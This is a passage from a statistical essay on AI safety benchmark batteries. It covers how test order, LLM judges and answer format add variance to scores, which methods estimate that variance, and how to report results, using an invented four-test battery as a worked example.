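A tester with random orders can estimate the order standard deviation from the spread between sessions, after subtracting the part due to sampling. This takes more orders than one might expect. If order effects follow a bell curve and sampling noise is negligible, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation is:

| Random orders | Interval, as a multiple of the estimate |
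|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 to 32 |
| 4 | 0.57 to 3.7 |
| 8 | 0.66 to 2.0 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 |
| 50 | 0.84 to 1.2 |

If four test orders give an estimate of 4 points, the true value could be anywhere from 2.3 points, which would barely matter to most decisions, to 15 points, which could make the score useless.

Scores in the invented battery don't follow a bell curve, because B scores either 80% or 88% depending on whether A comes before it. Four random orders can therefore miss the order effect. There is a 1 in 8 chance that A comes before B in all four or in none, and the estimated order variance is then zero apart from noise.

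Repeating the battery in one order doesn't measure how much scores vary with order. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B's scores over three runs with no earlier tasks had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points, although earlier tasks affected this model more than any other tested.

Uncertainty in the variance estimate also widens the margin around the score. When most of the error comes from test order and the tester has estimated it from four orders, the multiplier for a 95% margin is 3.18 instead of 1.96. With eight orders, it is 2.36.

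### Mixed models, Bayesian models and permutation tests

A **mixed model** gives every item and every order its own deviation from the overall mean and estimates how much those deviations vary. Messing fits one with the free R package lme4. For a battery, the model would have random terms for items, orders and their combination. Keller and colleagues use a log-odds version.

Mixed models use all the data and can handle missing sessions. However, with only four orders they often estimate the order variance as exactly zero, and a tester who accepts that estimate will publish a margin of error that is too narrow. If the tester chose the orders deliberately, it is better to enter them as fixed effects. Messing does this with judges and temperature settings because researchers usually choose them deliberately.

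**Hierarchical Bayesian models** have the same structure but add a prior, a statement of which values are plausible before seeing the data. They also let related estimates inform one another. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) provides software for this from the UK's AI Security Institute, intended to work even with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. A Bayesian model usually won't estimate the order variance as exactly zero, and its intervals for the score include the uncertainty about that variance.

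With few orders, though, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. Luettgau and colleagues assume in one example that the standard deviation between subject areas is probably below about 0.2 in log-odds. That prior may be fine for subject areas, but a tester shouldn't copy it for orders. A's effect on B, a change from 80% to 88%, corresponds to an order standard deviation of 0.30. The chance of a value at least that large is only about 1 in 400 under that prior, but a little over half under a prior five times as wide. A tester should therefore base the prior on measured order effects and report the result under at least two priors.

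Hardy and colleagues faced the same shortage because each of the nine benchmarks on one leaderboard had only two or three scaffolds. They analysed the nine together to estimate the scaffold effects better, but warn that a prior can produce an estimate even where the data contain no relevant comparison. Pooling the tests in a battery can also hide differences between them. In the invented battery, A has no order effect and the other three tests do, so a shared estimate would be too high for A and too low for the others.

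Luettgau and colleagues also suggest calling two models equivalent if the narrower of their intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. I would not use this rule for safety scores, because a wide enough interval will contain almost any narrower one.

**Permutation tests** require neither a prior nor an assumption that the data are normally distributed. To test whether A affects B, the tester compares B's average in sessions where A came earlier with its average in the other sessions, then repeatedly shuffles the session labels and counts how often a difference at least as large appears. Chandrahas's library does this for paired item scores by randomly reversing the sign of each item's difference. For an order effect, the tester has to shuffle whole sessions, because the 500 answers in a session share the same history.

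The reshuffling also has to follow the design. With eight random orders, four of them with A before B, there are 70 ways to assign the labels, so the smallest possible two-sided *p*-value is 2/70, or 0.03. In a Williams design for four tests, each order has a reversed partner, which leaves four possible patterns per square. The smallest *p*-value is then 0.5 for one square, 0.125 for two and 0.03 for three. A tester with eight balanced sessions, or two squares, can't reach the 5% level by this method, however large the effect. Permutation tests also don't estimate the order variance, so they can supplement the other methods but not replace them.

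For most batteries, it is probably best to treat a small balanced set of orders as fixed and report every session's score. A mixed model becomes worthwhile with about 20 random orders. With a number of orders between these, a Bayesian model is the most informative if the tester is willing to defend the prior.

### Judges can matter more than items

Messing applied this kind of analysis to AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, which also funded the work. Three language models judged 141 responses from four models, using several wordings of the judging prompt. About 94% of the responses were safe, and the judges disagreed mainly about the rest. The variance of the average score had these main parts:

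| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Choice of judge | 43.8% |
| Differences between items within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Judges disagreeing about particular items | 16.7% |
| Judges reacting differently to the prompt wording | 12.4% |
| Wording of the prompt, on its own | Under 0.5% |

The three components that involve judges make up 73% of the variance, and between 68% and 83% after removing any one judge. Across this benchmark and a study of political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, so the true errors were roughly two to three times as large. These larger errors include the uncertainty from generalising to other judges. The error is smaller if the claim is only about scores from a fixed panel, just as it is for a fixed set of orders.

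Messing also projected that using three judges and three prompt wordings instead of one of each would halve the error at nine times the cost. Adding more wordings and eight repeats would cost 120 times as much and reduce the error by only another 5%. Several judges should therefore score at least a sample of a battery's answers. With *J* judges, the choice of judge adds σ²(judges)/*J* to the variance, and adding items doesn't shrink this term.

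When the same judge scores every model, its general strictness cancels out of the comparison, but its preference for one model's style does not. In Anand's study of chat benchmarks, this preference limited how reliably a single judge could rank models, no matter how many items there were. On MT-Bench, the limit was 0.60 with a pool of nine judges that included a deliberately weak one, and 0.80 with a pool of six current models.

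Asking judges to choose between two answers, instead of scoring each one separately, raised the limit to 0.986. But a model then won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. The usual remedy for this order effect is to show each pair in both orders.

### Order beside wording and answer format

None of these analyses includes a term for the order of whole tests, so the share of a safety battery's variance that test order usually causes is unknown. The published effects of other choices give some sense of scale. If a choice has two conditions and each applies in half the runs, the standard deviation due to that choice is half the difference between the two conditions' mean scores.

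| Change in the test | Difference in score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A before B, invented battery | 8 points | 4 points |
| Twenty ordinary tasks first, seven models (Sun and colleagues) | 9 to 52 points | 4 to 26 points |
| Open-ended answers instead of multiple choice, three safety tests (Gringras) | 6 to 20 points | 3 to 10 points |
| Four wordings of an ability test (Messing) | Up to 1.4 points | Up to 0.7 points |

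Answer format deserves as much attention as order. Gringras gave five models the same items as multiple-choice and as open-ended questions. On a test of social bias, the safe rate rose from 83.0% with multiple choice to 99.2% with open-ended answers, mainly because models could explain that a passage didn't contain enough information. On sycophancy, it rose from 33.7% to 53.3%, but the gain ranged from 3 points for GPT-5.2 to 33 for Claude Opus 4.6. A tester who changes the format between two versions of a battery could easily mistake the effect of that change for progress.

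The small effect of wording depends on which rewordings are included. Messing left out a fifth version of the ability test that didn't tell models to answer with a letter, so many responses were cut off. Including it and scoring those responses as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%. Order variance depends just as much on which orders the tester allows. If a battery's rules always put A last, B's order variance falls to zero, although B is as sensitive to A as before.

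### A reporting table

Results in continual learning, where a model trains on one task after another, also depend on task order. *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?* (2026) compared algorithms for predicting traffic movement over 24 task orders and found that changing the order could move a score far more than changing the algorithm. It recommends three practices that also apply to a safety battery: stating which orders lie behind every average, reporting results by order and by starting task, and fixing any weighting before seeing the outcomes.

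The table below gives the results of test B for the two models from the previous section. Both score 80% in a fresh context, but only the first gains 8 points after test A. The tester ran two Williams squares, swapping A and B in the second. Figures in brackets are standard errors in points, for items like those in the test. They are based on an assumed correlation of 0.5 between an item's difficulty for one model and its difficulty for the other.

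| What to report | First model | Second model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main score: isolated score, from the sessions where B came first | 80% (1.5) | 80% (1.5) | 0 (1.8) |
| Average over the eight orders | 84% (1.2) | 80% (1.3) | 4 (1.3) |
| Score after A | 88% (1.1) | 80% (1.4) | 8 (1.4) |
| Orders used | ABDC, BCAD, CDBA, DACB, BADC, ACBD, CDAB, DBCA | The same | |
| Sessions | 8 | 8 | |
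| Items, and answers to each per session | 500, 1 | 500, 1 | |
| Score at positions 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 80%, 84%, 84%, 88% | 80% at each | |
| Variance between items | 600 | 800 | |
| Variance between orders | 16 | 0 | |
| Variance from item-by-order and repeats together | 728 | 800 | |
| Variance from the judge | Not estimated: one judge | Not estimated: one judge | |

The variances are in squared points for a single answer. The last two rows are deliberately incomplete. With one answer per item in each session, the tester can't separate item-by-order variance from variance between repeated answers, and with one judge, the tester can't estimate judge variance. Leaving out the judge row would suggest that judge variance was zero.

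The scores by position should appear with the list of orders, because the first model's rise from 80% to 88% comes from A, not from position.

The difference between two models needs its own standard error, because both models answered the same items. For the order-averaged scores, treating the two models' results as independent would give a standard error of 1.8 points instead of 1.3. Miller recommends also publishing the correlation between the models' item scores, so that readers can check the calculation.

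Running both models in the same orders doesn't cancel the order error here, because only the first model reacts to A. If both models had run in only one random order, the difference on B would have a standard error of 4 points from order alone. Under the usual rule of 1.96 standard errors, the tester couldn't detect a difference smaller than about 8 points, even with unlimited items.

Each test in the battery needs its own table. A single safety score would hide differences in how the tests react to order, and its ranking of models may not be reliable. Gringras estimated how reliably four safety and ability benchmarks ranked six models overall and got 0.000 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.752. Four benchmarks were too few to show whether the overall ranking was worthless or fairly reliable.
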